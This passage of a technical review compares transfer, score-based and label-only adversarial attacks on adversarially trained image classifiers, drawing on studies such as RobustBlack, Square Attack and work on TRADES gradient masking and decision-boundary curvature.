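Examples from the wide ordinary network fooled the ordinary target on every image but lowered the PGD-trained target's accuracy by only 1.3 points. A tester who tried only this surrogate would have concluded that the defence was almost perfect. Examples from the PGD-trained copy lowered the same target's accuracy by 23.1 points, about 62% of the 37.3-point drop from white-box PGD with the same number of steps. With 20 steps, the white-box attack reduced the target's accuracy to 45.8%.

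Adversarial examples made on PGD-trained surrogates worked poorly against the ordinary target, which kept nearly 80% accuracy, so a surrogate that works well against one kind of target can work poorly against the other.

Transferred examples lowered the ordinary target's accuracy to 0.0%, slightly below the 4.1% left by white-box PGD. Both attacks had the same perturbation limit, so PGD must have missed some adversarial examples on that network. On the PGD-trained target, transferred examples did not lower overall accuracy more than white-box PGD did.

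Width also affected transfer, since adversarial examples made on a wide PGD-trained network lowered a wide target's accuracy by eight points more than examples made on a standard-width one. Mądry and colleagues concluded that greater capacity makes transfer harder, partly because the target kept 64.2% accuracy when both PGD-trained networks were wide and 57.7% when both were of standard width. But that gap may reflect the wide network's higher accuracy on clean images. The standard-width network fell 21.7 points from 79.4%, and the wide one fell 23.1 points from 87.3%, so both lost a little over a quarter of their clean accuracy.

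An attack that is strong on the surrogate can also be weak on the target. In the white-box tests, PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss was nearly as effective as ordinary PGD. But when Mądry and colleagues transferred examples from the PGD-trained copy, the target kept 78.7% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner examples, compared with 64.2% under ordinary PGD examples and 67.0% under FGSM examples. FGSM takes only one step, yet its examples transferred better than those made with 30 steps on the Carlini-Wagner loss. The attacks differed in both loss and number of steps, so these results don't isolate the effect of either.

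On MNIST, transfer attacks had little effect. The most effective one used FGSM examples made on a network with a different architecture and reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 95.4%, while the strongest white-box attack reduced it to 89.3%.

### Thirteen attacks on a PGD-trained ImageNet network

*RobustBlack*, by Djilani and colleagues, added newer attacks and much stronger defences to the comparison. Their main tests used RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet images and its ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. They first attacked two ResNet-50 networks, one ordinary and one PGD-trained, so that the target's architecture could not explain any difference.

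Nine of the 13 attacks were pure transfer attacks, which used an ordinary WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate. Two, the score-based Square Attack and the label-only SignFlip, were pure query attacks with up to 1,000 queries per image. The other two were hybrids. BASES used ten ordinary surrogates, and TREMBA used four to train a generator of perturbations, then used queries to search the generator's outputs.

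The table shows attack success rates for six of the attacks at two perturbation limits.

| Attack | Ordinary, ε = 4/255 | PGD-trained, ε = 4/255 | Ordinary, ε = 16/255 | PGD-trained, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.77% | 1.53% | 88.79% | 10.52% |
| DI-FGSM | 71.31% | 1.94% | 94.55% | 12.11% |
| Admix | 77.90% | 2.54% | 98.28% | 14.24% |
| LGV | 90.11% | 1.33% | 99.66% | 15.16% |
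| BASES | 81.08% | 2.83% | 99.56% | 13.76% |
| TREMBA | 89.56% | 3.56% | 99.84% | 32.67% |

With perturbations of 4/255, attacks that fooled the ordinary network on most images fooled the PGD-trained one on fewer than 4%. The refinements that made some attacks stronger than others made almost no difference against the PGD-trained network. LGV beat MI-FGSM by 32 percentage points on the ordinary network, but both fooled the PGD-trained one on about 1.5% of images.

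The two query attacks did better than nearly all of the transfer attacks on the PGD-trained network. SignFlip succeeded on 4.29% of images and Square Attack on 16.05%, the highest rate of the 13 black-box attacks. AutoAttack, which has access to the weights, succeeded on 43.84%. Square Attack probably has an advantage because it needs no surrogate, so it isn't weakened by differences between a surrogate and the target.

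These success rates are best read as shares of the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, although Djilani and colleagues say they are shares of all inputs. In one test, MI-FGSM had a success rate of 0.51% on a robust Swin-L in every run. That would be 25.5 of the 5,000 images, which is impossible, but it matches 20 of the roughly 3,950 images that Swin-L classifies correctly without an attack.

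Djilani and colleagues write in a summary of their findings that adversarial training reduced Square Attack's success rate from 79.04% to 16.06%, but it is unclear which perturbation limit the first figure comes from. Their discussion links the 79% to tests at ε = 16/255 with twice as many queries, and describes the gap between the ordinary and PGD-trained networks as narrowing. The 16% is for the PGD-trained network at ε = 4/255, but the 79% appears in none of the tables. If the 79% comes from the larger limit, the drop reflects both adversarial training and a smaller ε. For the ordinary network at 4/255, they report only that Square Attack's success rate exceeded 40%.

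More computation did little to help the other attacks. At 4/255, quadrupling the budget raised TREMBA's success on the PGD-trained network from 3.56% to 5.24%. BASES used the extra budget for more PGD steps on the surrogates, and its success fell slightly, to 2.56%. At 16/255, running DI-FGSM for five times as many steps raised its success only from 12.11% to 14.38%. The attacks failed because they used the wrong surrogates, which more steps could not correct.

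### Stronger defences against the same attacks

Djilani and colleagues then extended the test to nine networks from RobustBench. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 were trained with plain PGD. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, and Swin-L, a transformer, were adversarially trained for much longer, with pretraining, heavy data augmentation and weight averaging. The success rates below are at ε = 4/255, and MI-FGSM and the hybrids used ordinary surrogates.

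| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (white-box) | 50.53% | 43.84% | 25.95% | 25.98% |
| Square Attack | 20.58% | 16.05% | 8.56% | 8.65% |
| SignFlip | 4.60% | 4.29% | 1.42% | 1.65% |
| TREMBA | 4.06% | 3.56% | 1.47% | 1.25% |
| BASES | 2.36% | 2.83% | 1.16% | 1.26% |
| MI-FGSM | 1.28% | 1.68% | 0.49% | 0.56% |

Networks trained with the stronger recipe were harder to fool with every attack, including black-box attacks. Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness is a reasonable proxy for black-box robustness. This holds when comparing training recipes, but less well when comparing networks trained with the same recipe. ResNet-50 was more robust than ResNet-18 to AutoAttack but slightly more vulnerable to MI-FGSM and BASES. Among networks trained with the stronger recipe, greater size reduced AutoAttack's success rate by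 one or two points but had no consistent effect on the success of black-box attacks. Success rates were already so low that a better defence could reduce them only slightly.

### What changes when the surrogate is robust

All the surrogates in the study so far had been ordinary networks. Attackers can also use robust networks, because researchers publish their weights. Djilani and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks with a robust WideResNet-101-2 as the surrogate and, for comparison, with an ordinary network of the same design. For the ensemble attacks, they also used a robust Swin-B, a smaller relative of Swin-L.

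| Target | MI-FGSM, ordinary surrogate | MI-FGSM, robust surrogate | BASES, ordinary surrogates | BASES, robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 15.96% | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| PGD-trained ResNet-18 | 0.98% | 12.44% | 2.36% | 11.95% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 0.60% | 9.67% | 1.16% | 12.02% |
| Robust Swin-L | 0.51% | 8.94% | 1.26% | 12.55% |

With robust surrogates, BASES succeeded ten times as often against Swin-L, fooling it on about 495 of the roughly 3,950 images it had classified correctly, up from about 50. Across all the attacks and robust targets, robust surrogates raised success by about 6.5 percentage points on average. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, they lowered success by 35 points on average, in line with Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results.

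The surrogate's robustness seems to account for most of the effect, and its similarity to the target for little. Swin-B may have given BASES an unusually good match for Swin-L, since the two share a basic design and come from the same research team. But BASES did almost as well on ConvNeXt-L and ResNet-18, which are convolutional networks, and MI-FGSM gained nearly as much with the WideResNet alone.

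Using a robust surrogate also moved MI-FGSM slightly ahead of Square Attack against Swin-L. MI-FGSM succeeded on 8.94% of images without querying the target, while Square Attack used up to 1,000 queries. BASES did better than both at 12.55%, but this is less than half of AutoAttack's 25.98%. A robust surrogate therefore narrows the gap between black-box and white-box attackers but does not close it.

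LGV gained almost nothing from a robust surrogate because its extra training at a high learning rate removed the surrogate's robustness, which supports the same explanation. AutoAttack reduced all ten of the saved LGV networks that the researchers tested to 0% accuracy, while the networks that GHOST derived from the same surrogate kept 51.54% on average. GHOST did better against the PGD-trained ResNet-18, succeeding on 14.15% of images compared with 2.78% for LGV. LGV did far better against the ordinary ResNet-50, succeeding on 81.34% compared with 17.95% for GHOST.

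To test the gradient explanation, the researchers compared networks' input gradients on 1,000 images. Robust targets' gradients were closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even when the architectures were very different. In the formula above, a robust surrogate gives the attacker a higher p.

An attacker still has to guess what kind of network the target is. Using a robust surrogate against an ordinary target would eliminate most of BASES's success. But the guess isn't hard to check, since the attacker can send the target a few adversarial examples made on each kind of network and see which ones work.

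### Why a mixed defence did worse than its rank

One of the nine networks mixed the predictions of a robust Swin-L and an ordinary ConvNeXtV2-L to get the robustness of the first and the higher clean accuracy of the second. The combined network ranked second on RobustBench, and AutoAttack succeeded on 25.48% of the images the network classified correctly, the lowest rate in the study.

The defences ranked differently under transfer attacks from ordinary surrogates, with the mixed defence the most vulnerable of the three. MI-FGSM succeeded on 2.03% of images against the mixed defence, compared with 0.56% against Swin-L and 1.68% against the plain PGD-trained ResNet-50. For BASES, the rates were 4.77%, 1.26% and 2.83% respectively.

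Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary half is the cause. Suppose the robust half gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and a wrong class 0.4, while the ordinary half gives the correct class 0.95. A simple average gives the correct class about 0.78. An adversarial example made on another ordinary network may leave the robust half's probabilities unchanged but lower the ordinary half's probability for the correct class to 0.02. The average is then 0.31, so the prediction is wrong, although the robust half alone would have been right. The real defence adjusts the robust half's confidence before mixing, which limits such cases to images on which that half has low confidence.

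If this explanation is correct, the weakness should disappear when the attacker uses robust surrogates, and it did. With these surrogates, MI-FGSM succeeded on 7.59% of images against the mixed defence and 8.94% against Swin-L, while BASES succeeded on 11.77% and 12.55%, respectively. The weakness also depended on the perturbation limit. At 16/255, the mixed defence was no longer worse than the PGD-trained ResNet-50, as MI-FGSM from an ordinary surrogate succeeded on 6.23% of images against the mixed defence and 11.24% against the ResNet-50.

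AutoAttack still did far better against the mixed defence than any transfer attack. But a ranking of defences based on AutoAttack may not hold for attackers whose surrogate models resemble one part of the defence.

### What other benchmarks mean by "defended"

Many reports of high transfer success against "adversarially trained" networks concern a different kind of training, so they don't necessarily conflict with these results. The papers that introduced momentum, varied inputs and smoothed gradients between 2018 and 2019 tested the Inception networks that Tramèr and colleagues had trained on single-step examples in 2017, and generally allowed changes of up to 16/255. Djilani and colleagues put the success rate on such networks at over 40% for momentum combined with varied inputs, and about 60% for smoothed gradients combined with varied inputs. At the 16/255 limit, smoothed gradients with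 varied inputs succeeded on about 16% to 18% of images against the PGD-trained ResNet-50. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the surrogates and images differed.

BlackboxBench, published in 2025, implemented 59 black-box attacks and included adversarially trained networks. Djilani and colleagues report that it found better transfer when the surrogate and the target had the same kind of training, but that it did not use the newest robust models. *TransferBench*, a 2025 benchmark of ensemble attacks, criticises earlier evaluations for neglecting robust targets and the choice of surrogates. It also asks whether attackers need to query the target to refine these attacks. The *RobustBlack* results suggest that, for robust targets, the choice of surrogates matters more than querying. With ordinary surrogates, feedback from the target raised the success rate of BASES on Swin-L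 to only 1.26%.

The most worrying recent results come from a test with very generous limits. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 ImageNet architectures with "free" adversarial training, which is similar to PGD training but needs less computation because it uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. They chose four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. Their attack combined momentum with gradients averaged over progressively brighter versions of the image. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked images, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

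| Surrogates | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Awad and colleagues call this a paradox, because a defence that protects one network also helps attackers fool others. The right-hand column agrees with the results of Mądry and of Djilani. But the attack used a limit of 16/255, eight times the training limit of 2/255. White-box PGD at 5/255 had reduced all 36 adversarially trained networks to below 13% accuracy. The 13.16% is therefore weak evidence about robustness within the training limit. The difference between the two surrogate types is more informative, because the limit was the same for both.

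The left-hand column is harder to reconcile with the other studies. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates worked better even against ordinary targets, whereas Djilani and colleagues found that they worked much worse. The strength of the training may explain the difference. Training with a limit of 2/255 produces only mildly robust networks, and Djilani and colleagues cite earlier research in which weak adversarial training of the surrogate improved transfer. Strong training may make the surrogate too unlike an ordinary target. The larger attack limit could also contribute, since it allows changes big enough to alter parts of the object that any network would use.

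Awad and colleagues attribute the effect to features that adversarially trained networks share. If these networks all attend to the same parts of an object, a change to those parts should affect them all. Awad and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced two versions of the same network. For a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and background. The maps fit this explanation, but a few illustrative pictures are weak evidence. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on far more images. Their comparison shows that robust networks respond similarly, but it doesn't identify the features they share.

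Both teams argue that developers should test whether a new robust model helps attackers, as well as whether it withstands them. Djilani and colleagues found that, for the top 20 defences on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard, none of the developers had tested for both. Within the limit of 4/255, the help is modest. In their tests with robust surrogates, no attack succeeded on more than 15% of images against any robust target.

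## How well do attacks that only query the network work?

An attacker who can send images to a PGD-trained network and read its class scores can do almost as well as PGD, given enough queries, though a single image can take as many as a million. This attacker needs no surrogate network and so avoids the mismatch that defeats most transfer attacks. An attacker who sees only the predicted label needs far more queries for the same result. But Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, argue that PGD training gives some label-only attacks an advantage because it flattens the boundary between classes.

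### Estimating a gradient from scores

The most direct way to estimate the gradient without the weights is to change each pixel value slightly in both directions, querying the network each time to see how much the score changes. This takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 300,000 for a 224 by 224 ImageNet image. PGD needs a new gradient at every step, so the total soon reaches millions.

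Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced the cost by changing all the pixel values at once. Their attack uses natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising without gradients. It draws n lists of random numbers, u₁ to uₙ, each with one entry per pixel value, and estimates the gradient as

gradient ≈ 1/(2nσ) × the sum over i of [ F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ

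F is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, such as the probability of a wrong class, and σ sets the size of the test changes. If adding σuᵢ gives a higher F than subtracting it, the estimate moves towards uᵢ, and otherwise it moves away. Each list requires two queries. The attacker then runs PGD as usual, with the estimate in place of the true gradient.

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) is an older method that works almost the same way, except that every entry of its random lists is +1 or −1. Suppose F rises by 3 for each unit added to one pixel value and falls by 1 for each unit added to another. Testing the direction (1, 1) gives a slope of 2 and contributes (2, 2), whose second entry has the wrong sign. Testing (1, −1) gives a slope of 4 and contributes (4, −4). The average of the two contributions is (3, −1), the true gradient.

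Two tests are enough to estimate the gradient for two pixel values, but a real image would need thousands at every step, which is impractical. If F is nearly linear, an estimate from 50 random tests on a CIFAR-10 image has a cosine of only about 0.13 with the true gradient, where 1 would be a perfect match. The attack can still succeed because the errors are random and partly cancel over many steps.

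Ilyas and colleagues tested their attacks on an ordinary Inception v3 network with ε = 0.05, or about 13/255. The attacks were targeted, meaning each had to make the network predict a specific wrong class, chosen at random.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

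One commercial image classifier charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $22 if the classifier returned full probabilities and about $6,500 if it returned only labels.

### What gradient estimates find on PGD-trained networks

A gradient estimated from queries can guide an attack better than the true gradient. The estimate compares losses at inputs a definite distance apart, whereas the true gradient gives the slope at a single point, so the estimate can be unaffected by a small bend in the loss that misleads PGD. Single-step training can produce such a bend, as in the one-pixel loss 1 + δ³ − 0.1δ. At δ = 0 the slope is −0.1, so an attacker who follows it decreases δ and moves away from the highest loss. The losses at δ = 0.5 and δ = −0.5 are 1.075 and 0.925, so an attacker who compares them correctly increases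 δ.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used SPSA in this way to break several defences that had looked strong. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean an image before classifying it, dropped from 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%. A defence that compressed ImageNet pictures as JPEG files dropped from 15% to 0%.

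Uesato and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network remained robust in the same test, with 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, both at ε = 8/255. In an image-by-image comparison, SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images, so counting the successes of both attacks would lower accuracy from 47% to about 46.8%. The researchers called the evidence "far from conclusive", but it directly tests, for this network, whether gradient-free attacks find errors that PGD misses.

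*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reported a similar result for a network that had learned partly from unlabelled images. Its accuracy was 61.1% under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA, which used 40 steps and 8,192 samples per step. SPSA did better than PGD on relatively few images, and the two attacks usually reached similar losses.

The query attacker came within four points of PGD in both experiments, which is good evidence that PGD's results on the networks were accurate. However, 40 steps of 8,192 samples take more than 300,000 queries per image, so the experiments are less useful for judging the danger from an outsider who has to pay for each query or might attract attention by sending so many.

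### Square Attack's random search

Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built it on random search, which tries a random change, keeps it if it helps and discards it if it doesn't. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour by ε, choosing the direction at random.
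2. Pick a square at a random position. Its size follows a fixed schedule, with large squares first and small ones later.
3. For each colour, choose +ε or −ε at random and set the perturbation to that value throughout the square.
4. Query the network and subtract the highest wrong score from the correct score. If this margin is smaller than the best so far, keep the square. If not, restore what was there before.
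5. Repeat from step 2 until the margin is negative, which means that the prediction is wrong, or until the queries run out.

Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the highest wrong class scores 3, a margin of 2. If a new square changes the scores to 4.8 and 3.1, the margin drops to 1.7 and the attack keeps the square. If the next square raises the margin to 1.9, the attack discards it. Each attempt uses one query, and the attack never needs the gradient, so a flat or misleading gradient can't stop the search.

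On an ImageNet picture with the default settings, the squares start about 50 pixels wide and shrink to 3 pixels over 10,000 queries. This is similar to reducing the step size in a gradient search. The attack keeps nearly every pixel value at the edge of the allowed range throughout, because Andriushchenko and colleagues had noticed that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually do the same.

The shape of the changes matters because convolutional networks apply small square filters to an image, and a change affects a filter's output most when it covers the filter's whole window. A block of 4 by 4 pixels contains four complete 3 by 3 windows, while a 2 by 8 block of the same area contains none. In tests on an ordinary ResNet-50, attacks that changed scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average, compared with 73 for attacks that changed squares with one sign per colour.

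Ordinary networks were easy to fool. On one of the three ImageNet networks that Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked at ε = 0.05, the median number of queries was one, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images where the attack eventually succeeded. Fooling robust networks took far more queries.

### MNIST: a query attack that beats PGD

Mądry and colleagues released their PGD-trained MNIST network as a public challenge, and researchers spent years looking for better attacks on it. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack on the network at ε = 0.3, the perturbation limit used in training. They allowed 50 runs per image with up to 20,000 queries each, or one million in total, and counted the attack as successful on an image if any run fooled the network.

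Square Attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.25%, while the best white-box attack then known reduced it to 88.13%, a difference of 12 of the 10,000 test digits. On a network trained with TRADES, Square Attack did better than the best white-box attack, reducing accuracy to 92.58% rather than 93.33%, a difference of 75 digits.

Researchers have since tried other query attacks on the Mądry network. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) tested an attack that moves a group of candidate images towards their weighted average and adds random noise to each. The average gives more weight to the most successful candidates. The attack also used one million queries per image, spread over five runs. The table compares it with earlier attacks.

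| Attack on the PGD-trained MNIST network | Access | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Local Attack | White-box | 88.0% |
| Square Attack | Scores | 88.25% |
| Consensus-based attack | Scores | 88.53% |
| PGD | White-box | 89.62% |
| SignHunter | Scores | 91.47% |

PGD's 89.62% is close to the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues measured in their strongest run. Square Attack fooled the network on 137 more digits than PGD did, so it must have succeeded on at least 137 digits where PGD failed. By the same reasoning, the consensus-based attack succeeded on at least 109 such digits. Both gradient-free attacks found errors that PGD missed on a PGD-trained network, within the limit used in training.

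The thresholds this network learned probably explain part of the difference. If a small change to a pixel doesn't carry it across the threshold, the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. Square Attack can move a whole block of pixels from one end of the allowed range to the other in a single step, which carries some grey pixels across the threshold.

The correction is still small. Evaluating with PGD overstated robust accuracy by at least 1.4 points, and the network classified 88% of the digits correctly even after the attack had made a million queries on each of those digits. The best white-box attack is also slightly stronger than the best query attack.

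The gap between query attacks and the best white-box attacks is usually wider on photographs. In *RobustBlack*, Square Attack with 1,000 queries per image succeeded only about a third as often as AutoAttack against the PGD-trained ImageNet network.

### When TRADES masks its gradients

Square Attack's small lead on the TRADES digit network could be due to the quality of the earlier white-box attacks. Under some training settings, though, TRADES produces networks on which Square Attack beats PGD by a wide margin. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255, changing only the random seed. The table gives the accuracy of two of these networks under each attack.

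| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| 10-step PGD | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| Full AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The unstable network is only about half as robust as the regular one, even though it has higher accuracy on both clean and PGD-attacked images. Square Attack, which uses only the network's output scores, lowers its accuracy to 12.15%, seven points below what the stronger version of PGD achieves using the weights. This is gradient masking, and it leaves the network more vulnerable to query attacks than the PGD result suggests.

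On the network from the regular run, Square Attack did about as well as ten-step PGD and caused 88% of the errors that the full AutoAttack did. A query attacker can therefore get close to a good white-box attack on small photographs even without masking.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under ten-step PGD than under Square Attack. The main influence was β, the weight that TRADES puts on keeping the network's output stable. With batches of 256 images and a learning rate of 0.1, they found these numbers of unstable runs:

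| β | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 0 of 6 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 3 |
| 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

Batch size and learning rate also affected stability. On CIFAR-100 with β = 3, all ten runs were unstable with batches of 128, and none were unstable with batches of 512. Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 also removed the instability with batches of 128. Most of these runs kept the learning rate constant, which is unusual, but all three runs that lowered it during training at β = 1 were still unstable. Their average accuracy was 28.80% under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

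Single-step training fails for a similar reason. The network can reduce the stability penalty in TRADES by distorting its loss surface so that the training attack no longer finds effective changes to the image. During the unstable periods, the network sometimes classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, as FGSM-trained networks had done. Li and colleagues also found that when training went wrong, the gradient of the stability penalty jumped while the gradient of the ordinary loss hardly changed.

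Some networks recovered without help after an unusually large weight update, so Li and colleagues tried to provoke such an update. After each pass through the data, they measured how far the attack was from a local maximum of the loss. If the attack was converging badly, they added random noise to the first ten batches of the next pass. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from an average of 12.92% in unstable runs to 19.99%, about the same as in regular runs.

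Low β does not always cause masking. Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 vision transformer did best with β = 2 even under AutoAttack, which would have exposed a weakness to Square Attack. Choosing between networks by their accuracy under a short PGD attack is risky because it favours those with masking. Running Square Attack on the final candidates takes little compute and can catch this mistake.

### How an attack works with labels alone

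When an attacker sees only the predicted class and no scores, small changes to an image are informative only at a decision boundary, where they can change that class. Label-only attacks therefore usually start with an image that the network already assigns to a different class from the original, such as random noise or a picture of something else. They then move this image towards the original while keeping the prediction wrong. The attack succeeds once the image is within the perturbation limit of the original.

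The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this by trial and error. It takes a random step sideways along the boundary and a small step towards the original, and keeps the new image if the network still misclassifies it. HopSkipJump (2019) and GeoDA (2020) need fewer queries because they estimate which way the boundary faces. They repeat three steps:

1. Find a boundary point. The attacker queries the midpoint between the original and the misclassified image, keeps the half of the line that contains the boundary, and repeats.
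2. Estimate the boundary's direction. The attacker adds small random changes δ₁ to δₙ to the boundary point and queries each result. The estimate is the sum of φᵢδᵢ, rescaled to length 1, where φᵢ is +1 if the network misclassifies the changed image and −1 if it classifies it correctly.
3. Use the direction to find a closer boundary point. HopSkipJump moves from the boundary into the misclassified region and then searches back towards the original. GeoDA treats the boundary as flat, so it sets out from the original in the estimated direction until the label changes.

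The sum in the second step resembles the NES formula, with a label in place of the difference between two scores. Each query gives only a yes or no, so the attacker needs more queries for an equally good estimate.

In a made-up example of how the steps fit together, an image has two pixel values and the original is (0, 0). The network misclassifies every point (a, b) where a + 2b is greater than 5. The attacker starts at (10, 0), searches along the line to the original and finds the boundary at (5, 0), which is 5 away from the original.

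| Change to the boundary point | New value of a + 2b | Misclassified? | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 5.3 | Yes | (0.1, 0.1) |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 4.9 | No | (−0.1, 0.1) |
| (−0.1, 0.1) | 5.1 | Yes | (−0.1, 0.1) |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 4.7 | No | (0.1, 0.1) |

The contributions add up to (0, 0.4), so the estimated direction is (0, 1). Moving in that direction from the original, the attacker reaches the boundary at (0, 2.5), which halves the distance from 5 to 2.5. The true direction is (1, 2), and the nearest boundary point is also (1, 2), at a distance of 2.24. A rough estimate from four queries therefore achieved most of the possible improvement.

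This worked because the boundary is a straight line, so its direction is the same everywhere. On a curved boundary, the direction at (5, 0) might differ from the direction near the closest point, and a step based on it could lead to a worse point.

### PGD training flattens the boundary

If flat boundaries help label-only attackers, PGD training has a drawback, because several studies have found that it flattens them. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, reports that the boundaries of adversarially trained networks are farther from most images and less curved than those of ordinary networks. It also notes that penalising curvature during ordinary training gives robustness comparable to that from adversarial training. This suggests that flatness contributes to the networks' robustness, so a defender could not easily remove it and keep them as robust.

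Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, studied networks trained on CIFAR-10. They located points on the decision boundary around a few dozen test images and calculated how sharply the boundary bends in each direction. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it, and had a larger effect than the choice of architecture.

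Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, reached a similar conclusion by fitting circles to the boundary between successive points of a label-only attack. Sun compared networks at equal distances from the original image. On ImageNet, the boundaries of three robust ResNet-50s had roughly 11 to 22 times lower curvature than that of an ordinary ResNet-50 at the smallest distances measured, and 3 to 4 times lower at the largest.

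### The robustness gain

Rahmati and colleagues measured what this means for attackers by defining the robustness gain,

η = ℓ2 change needed to fool the PGD-trained network / ℓ2 change needed to fool the ordinary network

A gain of 1 means that PGD training did not help, and a higher gain means that it helped more. The experiment compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a PGD-trained one on ImageNet. The white-box attack was DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the prediction. It treats the decision boundary as flat, steps to the nearest point on it, and repeats until the prediction changes. The table shows results for 1,000 images that were classified correctly before the attack.

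| Network | ℓ2 change needed | Median steps | Most steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.209 | 4 | 15 |
| PGD-trained | 3.618 | 2 | 4 |

PGD training raised the necessary change about 17-fold. DeepFool also needed fewer steps on the trained network, as expected if its boundary is flatter.

The researchers then ran the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and GeoDA on 300 images. The gain was smaller against these label-only attacks than against DeepFool, and it was smallest when the attacker had few queries. Rahmati and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is much more effective against white-box than black-box attackers.

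They also found that two of the label-only attacks, HopSkipJump and GeoDA, needed changes of almost the same size on the ordinary network. On the PGD-trained network, GeoDA needed much smaller changes than HopSkipJump for the same number of queries. This is expected from the flatness argument, because GeoDA relies more heavily on the assumption that the boundary is flat.

### Does flatness explain the smaller gain?

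At every number of queries, every label-only attack needed larger changes to fool the PGD-trained network than the ordinary one. However, Rahmati and colleagues found that training increased the size of the change needed by a smaller factor for these attacks than for DeepFool.

A smaller factor would be expected even if both boundaries were equally flat. A label-only attack starts from an image far from the original, and the starting distance has little to do with how the network was trained. Before the attack has made much progress, the distances for the two networks will be similar and the gain will be close to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack always stops a certain distance beyond DeepFool's result, and that this excess is the same for both networks:

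| Excess distance | Ordinary network | PGD-trained network | Robustness gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.209 | 13.618 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.209 | 4.618 | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.309 | 3.718 | 12.0 |
| 0 | 0.209 | 3.618 | 17.3 |

More queries reduce the excess, so the gain rises towards 17 even though the calculation does not include curvature. Rahmati and colleagues observed the same pattern, with the lowest gains at the fewest queries. This pattern alone is therefore weak evidence that flatness helps the attacker.

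Later measurements of curvature don't settle the question. An attacker that has made few queries is still far from the original image, so flatness would best explain the low gains at that stage if adversarial training flattened distant parts of the boundary most. Paiton and colleagues found that it flattens distant parts less than nearby ones, and Sun found the same on ImageNet, the dataset that Rahmati and colleagues used. But on CIFAR-10, Sun found that the robust networks differed more from the ordinary one at the largest distance than at the smallest. Paiton and colleagues also found that the curvature of ordinary and adversarially trained networks differed less along random directions than along adversarial ones. Label-only attacks test random directions to estimate which way the boundary faces, so they may benefit less from the flattening than its overall size suggests.

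The comparison between HopSkipJump and GeoDA is better evidence, because a shared starting distance would not explain why one attack gained on the other only on the trained network. But it comes from 300 images and one pair of networks, and the attacks differ in more than their reliance on flatness. Sun and Paiton and colleagues confirmed the first step of the argument, that trained networks have flatter boundaries. They did not test the second step, because they did not measure the robustness gain.

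Later attacks have made more use of curvature. *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) searches along a semicircle that is sure to cross the boundary however much it curves. The attack is most efficient where curvature is low, and the researchers found low curvature to be common in widely used classifiers when the attacker will accept any wrong class. An ordinary network may therefore already be flat enough for this kind of attack, which would limit how much the extra flatness from PGD training can help the attacker.

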